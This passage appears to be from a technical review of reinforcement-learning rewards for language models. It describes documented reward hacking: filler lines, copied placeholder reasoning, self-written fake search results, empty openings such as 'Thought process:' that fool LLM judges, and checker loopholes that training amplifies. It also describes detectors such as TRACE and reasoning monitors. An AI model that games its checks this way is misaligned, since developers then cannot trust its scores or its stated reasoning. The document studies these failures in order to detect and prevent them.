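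Using the same evaluation for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *A Sober Look* reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% on MATH-500 before SimpleRL-Zoo training and 12.0% after it, while Zeng and colleagues report 29.6% and 59.0%. They used their simple prompt for this model, as they did for Llama, so a mismatched prompt in *A Sober Look* is a likely cause of the difference. It would have hidden most of the ability of both the base and trained models.

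On most benchmarks, their own comparison used greedy decoding for untrained models and a temperature of 1.0 for trained ones, so the reported gains also reflect the change in decoding.

### Reading the same answers twice

The most direct way to isolate format is to keep the responses and change only the extractor. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, did this for released base models and their RL-trained successors. He scored their responses with extractors copied from public code and with a fixed extractor that accepts an answer in a box or one clearly stated in the text. The format share is the part of the gain that disappears under the fixed extractor:

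$$\text{format share} = \frac{g_{\text{reported}} - g_{\text{fixed}}}{g_{\text{reported}}}$$

For example, Qwen2.5-7B might end a response to a science question with "The correct answer is B", while the SimpleRL-Zoo model trained from it puts B in a box. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the measured gain was 30.6 points with an extractor that reads only boxes. It was 9.8 points with the fixed extractor, so formatting accounted for 68% of the original gain.

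Lyu pooled such comparisons for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests outside maths. The average gain was 22.5 points with the copied extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one, a format share of 82%. To check the fixed extractor, he had language models read 2,720 of the responses without telling them which model wrote each one, and their readings gave a format share of 77%.

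This is strong evidence that a box-only extractor can create most of an apparent gain, but the 82% doesn't apply to published results, because Lyu used his own prompts and applied box-first extractors to tests for which their developers hadn't used them. With Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, which also looks for letters in the text, the format share was lower, at 56%, and the gain on the ARC-Challenge responses was only 1.0 point.

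One published result looks suspicious. Zeng and colleagues report that Mistral-Small-24B's score on MMLU, a four-option general-knowledge test where random guessing would give 25%, rose from 31.7% to 78.8% after training on about 8,000 maths problems. Before this training, the model already solved 78.6% of GSM8K, so it's hard to believe it knew so little. Answers the scorer couldn't read probably explain much of the 47-point gain, although nobody seems to have re-scored those responses.

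Formatting accounted for little of the measured gain when training didn't make models box their answers more often. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of readable answers were boxed both before and after training, and extractors that read only boxed answers showed almost no format gain. Formatting also accounted for only 2.1% of the gain (95% interval −18.5% to 19.9%) in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the RL method DAPO. The base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked.

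Lyu's format share doesn't count gains that come from stating an answer more often, because both extractors miss an answer that the model never states. In an early trial on MMLU, the fixed extractor found an answer in 54.8% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses before SimpleRL-Zoo training and 75.8% afterwards. Accuracy on those answers barely changed, from 55.8% to 56.7%. The overall score rose by 12.4 points, of which about 11.7 came from giving a readable answer more often. This helps users, but it is little evidence that the model knows more.

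Other work from 2026, which Lyu reviews, also finds gains from formatting within maths. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu trained models with GRPO and scored their answers both strictly and leniently. Most of the gain in strict accuracy came from a narrowing of the gap between strict and lenient accuracy. This needn't conflict with Lyu's results on MATH-500, because his base models already boxed most of their readable answers.

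In *Test-Time RL Alignment Exposes Task Familiarity Artifacts in LLM Benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel first adapted every model, including the base models, to the benchmark's format and type of question. The performance gap between the base models and their fine-tuned versions then largely disappeared. However, this adaptation changes the models' weights, so it may teach them more than how to format an answer.

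### When the extractor is wrong

A second extractor is useful only if its errors are known. In an audit of 500 GSM8K responses from the small public experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted each final answer. It agreed with the experimenter's labels on 48 of 50 responses. Based on its extractions, 140 of the 500 answers (28.0%) were correct.

Precision is the share of answers the extractor marks correct that really are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that it marks correct. The last column is calculated from the audit's counts.

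| Extractor | Precision | Recall | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (right number anywhere) | 0.703 | 0.964 | 38.4% |
| Last number in the response | 0.962 | 0.914 | 26.6% |
| Strict (answer tags only) | 0.957 | 0.314 | 9.2% |

The same responses score anywhere from 9.2% to 38.4%, depending on the extraction rule. The lenient extractor gave credit for numbers in the working that weren't the final answer. The strict one missed 96 of the 140 correct answers. The last-number rule was the most accurate.

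The experiment then used each extractor as the training reward. Training with the strict extractor raised strict accuracy from 10.0% to 27.0% and tag compliance from 41.7% to 89.0%. Last-number accuracy rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%, so about 15 of the 17 points were format gain. The formula for *R* and *C* gives only 11 points for readability, because the set of tagged responses changed during training and accuracy within it rose. The last-number extractor avoids this sampling problem.

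The last-number rule was the most faithful extractor, but it worked less well as a training reward than the lenient rule. On 50 test problems with greedy decoding, the model trained with the last-number reward scored 32%, compared with 46% for the lenient reward, 48% for the strict one and 46% before training. When answers were sampled and scored by the last-number rule, the lenient reward did best, with 34.3% compared with 32.5% for the last-number reward.

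This is weak evidence about which reward to choose. Each reward had only one run, and the 14-point drop below the untrained model is a difference of seven problems. The experimenter found that most of the additional errors were arithmetic mistakes rather than formatting errors, so there is no obvious reason to blame the extractor.

After a scoring program finds an answer, it must also determine whether the answer is correct. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), Huang and colleagues found that rule-based verifiers for maths often reject correct answers written differently from the reference, so their recall can be low even when their precision is high. A model whose answers are already correct and in the right place can then raise its score by learning the notation that the verifier accepts. Verifiers that use a language model accept more varied notation, but a model in training can learn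 to exploit them.

### Separating the two kinds of gain

A few measurements would let readers tell how much of a gain is format, and none of them requires another training run:

1. Researchers can test the untrained model with several prompts, including one with worked examples, and report the best result. A few-shot baseline alone isn't enough, because worked examples can also lower the score, as they did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.
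2. They can store the responses and score them with a strict and a lenient extractor. A gain that appears only under the strict one is mostly format. The lenient extractor needs its own audit, since it may accept numbers from the working.
3. They can report format compliance and the share of readable answers beside accuracy, before and after training. As Lyu points out, the extraction rate on the base model is available before any RL begins, so a developer can fix the extractor or prompt first.

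It also helps to count responses that contain no answer separately from those whose answer is in the wrong place, because a better extractor can recover only the misplaced answers.

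## How do models exploit format checks?

A format check tests for something a program can easily recognise, such as a pair of tags, in the hope that it comes with something harder to recognise, such as careful reasoning. A response exploits the check if it passes without that reasoning. Anyone who reads the code can usually invent such a response, but this shows only that a loophole exists. The loophole affects training if the model samples responses that use it and they receive higher rewards than the other responses to the same question.

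### Words and lines

A reward function that adds 0.2 to any response containing "Step" or "Therefore" would give the bonus to the wrong answer "Therefore, 17 times 24 is 398" but not to the correct answer "17 times 24 is 408". The "python" reward in *Spurious Rewards* worked the same way, and the model learned to earn it within 20 training steps.

Rewarding words that often appear in good reasoning isn't much safer. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles and found that responses containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" scored higher than those without. Responses containing "recheck" scored lower, perhaps because the model used the word when it was unsure. These are correlations, measured when the reward didn't depend on these words. A bonus for "verify" would lead the model to write it whether or not it verified anything.

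Another simple check counts lines. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had the language model Kimi K2 write 50 reward functions, then used each one to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on grade-school maths for 500 GRPO steps. The best-scoring function gives 3 points for at least three lines in the thinking block, 2 for two lines, 1 for one and −1 for none. The paper describes these as distinct lines, but the published code doesn't check for duplicates, so a model can earn all 3 points by writing "ok" on three lines.

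The researchers always added three base rewards. Two of them cover the tags and give up to 5 points in total. The third gives 3 points for an exact answer and −1.5 for a clearly wrong one. A fully tagged response therefore earns 8 points with an exact answer and 3.5 with a clearly wrong one.

| Response | Tags | Answer | Lines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, three lines of working | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
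| Right, one line of working | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Wrong, three lines of filler | 5 | −1.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Wrong, one line of filler | 5 | −1.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

With this reward, a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one, so the line bonus can't by itself make filler more rewarding than solving the problem. But when every answer in a group is wrong, adding filler is the easiest way to get a positive advantage. The answer reward can also be exploited, because it gives 0.9 points for a number within 10% of the right one. A model could get these points by estimating 17 × 24 as 400.

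To check whether the model padded its working, Ahmadi and colleagues counted the lines in its responses to 1,319 test problems. Correct responses averaged 6.47 lines and wrong ones 5.51. Arithmetic lines made up 63% of the working in correct responses and 51% in wrong ones. The researchers argue that padding would have made the two groups similar or reversed the difference, so they see no support for the simplest form of padding. They add that the audit "does not rule out subtler hacks".

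That caveat matters because the reward stops increasing at three lines. Padding would therefore show up in responses that stretch one or two real steps to three lines, and an average of six lines is little evidence of how common those are. About a tenth of the responses had three lines or fewer. A comparison with a model trained only on the base rewards would be more informative, since it would show how many lines the model writes when it isn't rewarded for them.

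The accuracy figures are encouraging but similarly incomplete. With the line-count reward, the model scored 64.9% when the extractor read only the solution tags (strict) and 66.9% when it could fall back on numbers elsewhere in the response (flexible). The best combination of five discovered rewards scored 66.0% and 67.3%, so these models lost little accuracy to misplaced answers. With the base rewards alone, strict accuracy was 43.8%, but the study leaves this baseline out of its comparison of strict and flexible scores, so we can't tell how much of the line-count reward's 21-point gain comes from better formatting. It could be a lot, since a combination of three discovered rewards scored only 58.5% under strict extraction but 67.7% under flexible extraction, about the same as the best models.

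The study ranks rewards by F1, which it describes as balancing correctness against format compliance. As defined there, F1 does no such thing. Every question counts as right, wrong or unreadable, so if *a* is the strict accuracy, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1+a}$$

and F1 puts the rewards in exactly the same order as accuracy. Ahmadi and colleagues also chose the best of the 50 rewards on the same test problems that they used to report its score, which probably flatters it slightly.

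### Rewards that made the model avoid the work

Two of the other generated functions are better evidence of exploitation, because accuracy collapsed during training.

One reward function was meant to stop the model from copying the answer into its reasoning. It gave −1 if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the thinking block and +1 otherwise. Working through a problem normally ends with writing the answer, so the function penalized it. The model learned to reason without ever writing the correct number and then guess, and its accuracy was 5.5%. The function also penalized reasoning that contained the answer only as part of another number, such as 18 when the answer was 8.

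The other function gave 3 points for a thinking block of 100 to 400 characters and −1 for any other length, regardless of content. Harder problems need longer working, but the model settled on short, incomplete derivations, and its accuracy was 9.4%.

The base rewards favoured right answers but did not prevent either collapse. A right answer earns 4.5 points more than a wrong one. Leaving the answer out of the working earns 2 extra points, so training favours the omission unless it lowers accuracy by more than 2/4.5, or about 44 percentage points. Staying within the length limit earns 4 extra points, so training favours short working unless longer working raises accuracy by more than 89 percentage points. Accuracy was 38 and 34 percentage points lower, respectively, than with the base rewards alone, and both drops were below these thresholds. Each of these rewards had only one run, but the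 results are consistent with the arithmetic.

Ahmadi and colleagues blame the collapses on harsh penalties without a correctness gate. That fits these two cases, but training also collapsed under a third reward, which gave bonuses only for correct answers and gave the largest bonus for the shortest working. A gate stops the model from earning a bonus on wrong answers, but it doesn't help if the bonus discourages the working that produces right ones.

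### Tags without reasoning

The simplest tag checks have loopholes that can be found without a training run. Open-R1's tag-counting function gives full marks to a response containing only the four tags, in any order. Requiring non-empty text between the tags would rule out that response, but a single word would be enough to pass.

Xie and colleagues consistently saw reward hacking under their early rules, which were loose rules of this kind. Their prompt shows the layout with placeholder text between the tags, and the reward depends on both the layout and the answer. The table lists the behaviours they describe. The second column matches each one with the type of rule they added later, although the matching is an interpretation.

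| Behaviour seen in training | Rule that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Answering directly, with no thinking block | Each tag exactly once, in order |
| Returning to the thinking phase after answering | Each tag exactly once, in order |
| Putting the reasoning inside the answer tags | Answer in an extractable, readable form |
| Adding irrelevant nonsense to the answer | Answer in an extractable, readable form |
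| Giving the right answer in a form the extractor can't read | Answer in an extractable, readable form |
| Guessing repeatedly without proper reasoning | Genuine reasoning in the thinking block |
| Repeating the question or copying the placeholder text | Genuine reasoning in the thinking block |

Giving a right answer in an unreadable form isn't really an exploit, because it loses the model reward. The other behaviours could all have passed a check that was too loose. For example, reasoning inside the answer tags passes if the extractor searches the whole answer field for the right names. The paper shows that these behaviours occurred but doesn't report how often, so we can't tell which were common.

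A program can easily test the order of tags, which also rules out repeated and nested ones, and it can test whether the answer has the expected form. Genuine reasoning is harder to test for. A program can reject a known phrase such as "thinking process here", but the model can paraphrase it, and a regular expression can't distinguish a deduction from a sentence that resembles one. Xie and colleagues don't explain how their rule makes this distinction, so their description of the final reward as "nearly unhackable" warrants some caution.

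The final reward gives 1 for the right format and −1 for the wrong one. A correct answer then adds 2, a wrong one subtracts 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one subtracts 2. A copied placeholder followed by a wrong answer would get −0.5 if it passed the format check. A response in the wrong format would get −3 if the software also treats its answer as unreadable, which it seems to do. This 2.5-point gap gives the model a strong incentive to produce the tags even when it has nothing useful to put in them.

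The model learned to solve the puzzles under the stricter rules. Its average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89%, and its responses grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens. Copying placeholders can't produce that accuracy, so the shortcuts didn't dominate. But the researchers changed the rules step by step during development and didn't report a matched run with the loose rules, so we don't know how much accuracy the stricter rules added.

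### Several answers at once

The puzzles in *Logic-RL* are a useful case for working out when guessing is worthwhile. Each character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. With three characters there are eight possible answers, and a well-formatted random guess has an expected reward of

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\times 3 + \tfrac{7}{8}\times(-0.5) \approx -0.06$$

With seven characters there are 128 possible answers, and the expected reward for a single guess falls to about −0.47. Guessing is therefore much worse than solving the puzzle, though still much better than breaking the format.

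If the extractor accepts any match, a model can exploit it by offering several answers. A response that listed all eight possibilities would contain the right one and could earn the full 3 points. Xie and colleagues report repeated guessing but don't say whether it ever earned reward this way. Requiring one pair of answer tags doesn't prevent this, because several answers fit inside one pair. The extractor also has to reject a field that contains more than one answer, or read only the last answer.

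For maths, an extractor that accepts the right number anywhere in the response has the same weakness, but training with one doesn't always lead to an exploit. In the small public experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, this kind of extractor didn't produce a worse model than the more accurate last-number rule. Listing numbers at random rarely produces the right one when the range is large, so solving the problem may have been easier to learn. A longer run could give a different result.

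### Search agents that write their own evidence

When a search agent writes a query between search tags, other software pauses generation, runs the search and inserts the results between information tags before the model continues. Because the inserted results are ordinary text, the model can also generate the information tags itself and fill them with invented results. The output would pass a check for complete tags, and the reasoning that follows would appear to rest on evidence.

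He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, added a rule against invented search results when they trained models to check factual claims. The software always inserts results immediately after a search request, so an information tag anywhere else must come from the model, and it reduces the format reward from 1 to 0. *Veri-R1* presents this rule as part of the reward's design, not as a response to a failed run, so it's better to treat invented results as a known risk than as a measured exploit. *Structure Over Scale* has a similar penalty for inventing another user turn.

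The position test is simple but indirect, since it checks where information tags appear rather than whether the software inserted them. In He and colleagues' setup, the model can search at most three times. If the software merely ignored a fourth request, the model could write its own information tags right after it and pass the test. This loophole is hypothetical, and the software could close it by recording the text it inserts and checking against that record.

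Other parts of the *Veri-R1* reward make invented evidence less useful. The model has to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and list the identifiers of its evidence. The full reward is

$$R = R_{\text{label}} \times w + R_{\text{evidence}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

A correct label gives *R*<sub>label</sub> = 2. The evidence reward is the overlap between the model's list and the reference list, from 0 to 1. For supported and refuted claims, the weight *w* is 1 if the model found all the reference evidence, 0.5 if it found more than half, and 0 otherwise. A model that invents its search results and guesses "supported" will rarely name the right identifiers, so it earns little even when the guess is correct. He and colleagues report that this weight prevented reward hacking in their ablation.

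Claims that lack enough information are an exception. They often have no evidence to find, so *w* is always 1 and a model can earn the full 2 points for the label without searching. A model could exploit this by choosing that label whenever a claim looks difficult. Nothing suggests that this happened, since larger models in the study underused the label.

Verma saw a related failure while training the search agent, which collected behaviour points without answering correctly until a gate tied those points to correctness. The book also mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, possibly in the same run. Removing behaviour rewards altogether led the agent to call its search tool excessively. When reward rises and evaluation scores fall, Verma advises developers to check the reward's components first and then audit the model's behaviour.

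### Checkers that accept wrong answers

A format reward gives credit to every wrong answer in the required layout. An accuracy reward can have a milder version of the same fault if its checker examines only part of the answer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built such a checker in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* to study its effect on training.

Each task gives the model six digits, all 1s and 2s, and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. For example, if the rule turns 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, the input 122112 becomes 122121121221. A response is correct if all 12 digits are right, but the checker reads only the last two. Each prompt also contains a hint with the right final pair and at least one error before it, such as 212121212121. A model that copies the hint therefore passes the check with a wrong answer.

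The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on examples that were 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers with a wrong final digit, so the model could already copy the hint before the next stage. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds, using 16 responses in each, and repeated this with five random seeds.

| Measure on test prompts | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the checker | 69.5% | 99.4% |
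| Fully correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Accepted but wrong | 39.1% | 97.2% |

All five seeds showed the same pattern. With another mix of examples, acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8% and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

The result may seem odd, because the checker gives a correct solution and a copied hint the same reward. The explanation is that training strengthens whatever the model already does more often. In the simplest version of the paper's analysis, the model has a single adjustable score for each of three kinds of response: correct, accepted but wrong, and rejected. If *p* is the share the checker accepts, the paper's growth equation reduces to

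$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_{\text{wrong}}}{p_{\text{correct}}} = (1-p)\,(p_{\text{wrong}} - p_{\text{correct}})$$

Here *p*<sub>wrong</sub> is the share of responses that are accepted but wrong. The gap widens if *p*<sub>wrong</sub> is larger than the share of correct responses. In the experiment, *p*<sub>wrong</sub> began at 39.1% and the share of correct responses at 30.5%, so the equation predicts the direction of the change.

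A real model's responses share parameters, which can shift this threshold. In Moya and colleagues' simulations with a simpler model, correctness fell throughout when half the accepted responses were initially wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were, and kept rising when 10% were. The same small fault in a checker can therefore reduce correctness in one run but not in another, depending on how often the model already exploits it.

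The experiment shows that training can amplify an exploit the model has already learned. It doesn't show that the model would have discovered the exploit, because the researchers put it in both the prompt and the fine-tuning data. They cite a less artificial case from Helff and colleagues (2026), who trained models to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The models often listed each example's label instead of giving a rule, and the checker accepted this because it tested only whether the labels were correct.

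Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot detect this problem from the training logs alone. If the logs contain only prompts, responses, the checker's verdicts and quantities calculated from them, they would be identical whether the accepted responses were right or wrong. Detecting the errors requires outside information, such as correct answers that a person has worked out for some of the prompts.

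The paper's repair builds on this. During training, it audits accepted responses to see whether they are correct and adjusts the update to make wrong ones less likely. When every accepted response was audited, 97.2% of final responses were correct, compared with 95.2% when a quarter were audited (about 72 per run). A simpler adjustment, which didn't try to preserve the rate at which acceptance grows, reached 98.4% and 96.1% respectively. The more elaborate method helped the model improve sooner but had no advantage at the end. A developer could check all 12 digits in this toy task, but audits are more useful when a full check of every response is impractical.

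### Judges misled by an empty opening

When answers can vary too much in wording for a rule to compare, developers may use a language model as the judge. They give it the question, the reference answer and the response, and ask whether the response is correct. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that shows the kind of reward hacking the rules in *DeepSeek-R1* were meant to avoid.

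In that run, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge. The model being trained collapsed to responses of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no solution after them. The judge kept marking them correct, even though it had the reference answer. This exploit arose during training without anyone planting it.

Zhao and colleagues then tested many judges with ten responses that contained no answer, including a space, single punctuation marks and the word "Solution" in several languages. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these responses on a set of questions from many subjects.

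| Judge | Average of ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude-4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

These rates explain the collapse. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer on 67.0% of the questions. A model that solved half of the questions and received credit for each correct answer would average 0.50, but it could average 0.67 by writing only those two words. The larger Qwen judge was also far easier to fool than the smaller one, so a larger judge is not necessarily more reliable.

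*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a later survey, overstates the finding by giving false positive rates as high as 80–90% for a range of models that includes GPT-o1 and Claude-4. Rates that high come from open models. On the questions in the table, GPT-o1 and Claude-4 accepted each of the ten responses at most 4.1% of the time, although GPT-o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time on another set of reasoning questions. All these judges are now more than a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

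The survey also covers a different kind of surface attack, on judges that look for harmful content. Inserting characters inside words changes how the judge splits the text into tokens and makes harmful content harder to recognise. Emojis can do this too, and cheerful ones also make the judge more likely to rate the content harmless. These are deliberate attacks, so they don't show that a model would learn the same tricks from a reward.

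To repair their judge, Zhao and colleagues generated worked solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it as incorrect. They then fine-tuned two Qwen models on these examples and 160,000 ordinary ones. On the questions in the table, the 7-billion-parameter model accepted none of the ten empty responses. It also agreed closely with human graders on ordinary responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

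The training examples didn't include the ten test responses, so the judge learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. But the 32-billion-parameter version still accepted a lone comma on 5.1% of the other reasoning questions. Even a low rate could matter on problems that the model being trained almost never solves, because an empty opening might be its most reliable source of reward.

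Among simpler measures, leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped substantially, possibly because the judge then has no problem to solve and can only compare the response with the reference answer. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, didn't reliably help and sometimes made the judge easier to fool.

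## Does a well-formed thinking block show that the model reasoned?

A tag check cannot show that a model reasoned. It tests whether there is text between two tags, and the result is the same whether or not the answer depends on that text. Three properties are easy to confuse here:

- The block is present, which a program can check.
- The block is sufficient, meaning that a reader could work out the answer from it.
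- The block is causally important, meaning that changing or removing it would change the model's answer.

The table shows how these come apart for "What is 17 times 24?"

| Thinking block | Present | Sufficient | Causally important |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words "reasoning process here" | Yes | No | No |
| 340 + 68, from a model that already had the answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Private shorthand that the model needs to reach 408 | Yes | No | Yes |
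| 340 + 68, from a model that needs this step to reach 408 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two blocks with 340 + 68 have identical text, so telling them apart requires altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

### Measuring the other two properties

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured the two properties that a tag check misses, whether the reasoning is verifiable and whether it is causally important.

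Their measure of causal importance, CIR, cuts the reasoning short. The software keeps the first *k* tokens of a block, forces the model to answer, and records the probability *p_k* of the answer that the model originally gave. It compares this with *p_T*, the probability after all *T* tokens, and averages over every cutting point:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. Suppose the probability of 408 is 0.1 for the first half of the block and 0.9 for the second half. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence in the first half is about 0.53, so CIR is about 0.27. If the probability is already 0.85 at the start, CIR is at most about 0.004.

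The measure of sufficiency, SR, uses GPT-4o-mini as the reader. The software deletes the final answer from the reasoning so that GPT-4o-mini can't copy it. GPT-4o-mini then follows the remaining steps twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a capable reader can fill in missing steps, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

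### What training on answers did to the reasoning

Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They ran GRPO on 20,000 examples for each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked problems that includes rotating matrices, counting letters and geometry. The prompt asked for think and answer tags in nearly the same words as DeepSeek's template, but the reward depended on the answer, and the paper describes no separate format reward.

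For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. These declines in reasoning quality fit the title's claim that outcome rewards don't guarantee good reasoning. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model had effectively chosen its answer before writing the thinking block on tasks where CIR was close to 0.

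A low CIR doesn't always mean that the model didn't need its reasoning. A model could work out the answer in the first 15% of its thinking block and spend the rest checking it. If the probability of the answer jumped from 0.1 to 0.9 at the 15% mark, CIR would be only about 0.08.

A control experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained the same model again with a prompt to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average 5 percentage points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. The written reasoning evidently contributed little on the first group of tasks and a good deal on the rest.

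Both measures, CIR and SR, rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than about 50 points. The threshold is approximate, since on the hardest MATH problems accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Perhaps training preserves useful reasoning mainly where the model can't do the task without it.

On a matrix task, for example, the 3-billion-parameter model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices. On futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, Llama's thinking block eventually contained only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt, which would pass a check for non-empty tags. *Logic-RL* reported the same copying under a loose format reward, but Llama apparently copied the placeholder without any reward for tags.

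### Teaching and rewarding better reasoning

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first used eight tasks with CIR and SR close to 0. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to write out solutions to these tasks as if teaching a student. They then fine-tuned the model on the reasoning, without the final answers, and ran reinforcement learning as before. The values are approximate averages at the end of training.

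| Expert examples | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger sets of examples. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, by contrast, accuracy fell after fine-tuning. The results differ perhaps because Yu and colleagues used at most 512 examples, all of them detailed, on tasks where the model did not already reason well.

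The second remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward and needs no expert examples. A weight of 1 worked best. At that weight, a clear but wrong response can receive as much reward as a correct but vague one, as with an equally weighted format reward. Accuracy still stayed close to that of ordinary training, and rewarding either measure generally raised the other. The bonus didn't reliably improve accuracy on tasks the model could hardly do at the start.

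A model could exploit the SR bonus by repeating the question in its thinking block, since the reader would then have the question both times. The researchers checked for this with a stricter score that also removes paraphrases of the question, and that score still rose. *CRoS* (2026), a later preprint, proposes another causality reward, based on scrambled reasoning.

### A thinking block of almost nothing

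Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, describe a run in which the reasoning disappeared altogether. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a given benchmark, and they wanted it to explain its choice.

A correct choice earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. A response also gained 0.5 points for including the think tag and lost 0.5 for omitting it, and the same applied to the label "Answer:". Late in training, at around 23,000 steps, the responses became much longer and the reward dropped sharply. The model then cut its output to 9 tokens, only what it needed for the format reward and the prediction. Output stayed at that length, and the reward recovered to about its earlier level.

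The reward values may explain why training favored short responses. A random guess between two answers, in the right format, earns 4 points half the time and −2 otherwise, an average of +1. A response that runs out of tokens before its answer gets −3 at best. If the long responses were hitting the 3,600-token limit, dropping the reasoning was a quick way to raise the reward. Once every rollout was nine tokens long, there were no reasoned responses left to compare them with. Mule and colleagues don't test this explanation.

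There is a good argument that the collapse was simply efficient, though the researchers call it a clear case of reward hacking. Written reasoning wasn't necessary for a good prediction on this test. The same model reached 77.1% accuracy when the researchers fine-tuned it to output only the label, compared with 72.7% for this reinforcement learning recipe and 71.4% for one that first taught the model to reason from examples. GPT-5 scored 61.1% with its highest reasoning effort. A pair counts as correct only if the model picks the right idea in both orders, so random guessing would give 25%.

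Reasoning may have helped the model generalise, but the difference was small for a test of 705 pairs. On these pairs, which came from other fields such as speech synthesis, the model whose training included reasoning examples scored 48.4%, against 45.7% for the label-only model.

The collapse counts as reward hacking for the format reward but not for the accuracy reward. The model earned the accuracy reward by predicting well, as intended, but it earned the format reward without writing the explanation that the tags were supposed to contain. This saves tokens at no loss to a developer who only wants predictions, but it leaves a developer who wants reasons with none.

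Mule and colleagues tried to fix the empty blocks by penalising responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthening the penalty for drifting from the reference model, but the model began repeating three or four sentences before its prediction. In another run, which started from reasoning examples and used Dr. GRPO, the explanations shrank to superficial claims, such as that one idea was "more recent" when neither had a date. These outputs are arguably worse than empty blocks, because a reader might believe an invented reason.

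### Testing how early the answer is ready

Reasoning can also look complete when the model got its answer by a shortcut. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this, called TRACE, in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* They assume that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem, so a model that exploits one can earn its reward before it has finished reasoning.

The test works as follows:

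1. The software cuts the reasoning at several points, measured as percentages of its length.
2. At each cut it closes the think tag and opens the answer tag, which forces an answer. For maths it samples five.
3. It calculates the average reward of these answers and plots it against the percentage of reasoning kept.
4. The TRACE score is the area under this curve.

The area is 0.1 if the answer earns nothing until 90% of the way through and full reward after that, and 0.9 if it earns full reward from the 10% point. An area above the average for the model before reinforcement learning counts as a sign of hacking.

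TRACE and CIR both cut the reasoning short, but CIR tracks the probability of the model's own final answer, right or wrong, while TRACE tracks the reward.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues planted loopholes in training. In maths, they disguised the correct answer as a problem number in the prompt, or had the checker accept any negative number. In programming, they put the solution in the prompt, or had the checker accept any program containing the keyword "else". They labelled a response as hacking if it failed when the loophole was removed or the hint was wrong.

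TRACE was compared with a monitor, a larger language model that read the reasoning for signs of exploitation. Both were scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that were hacks with the share of hacks that were flagged. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained with hints in the prompt, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in maths and the monitor about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1.

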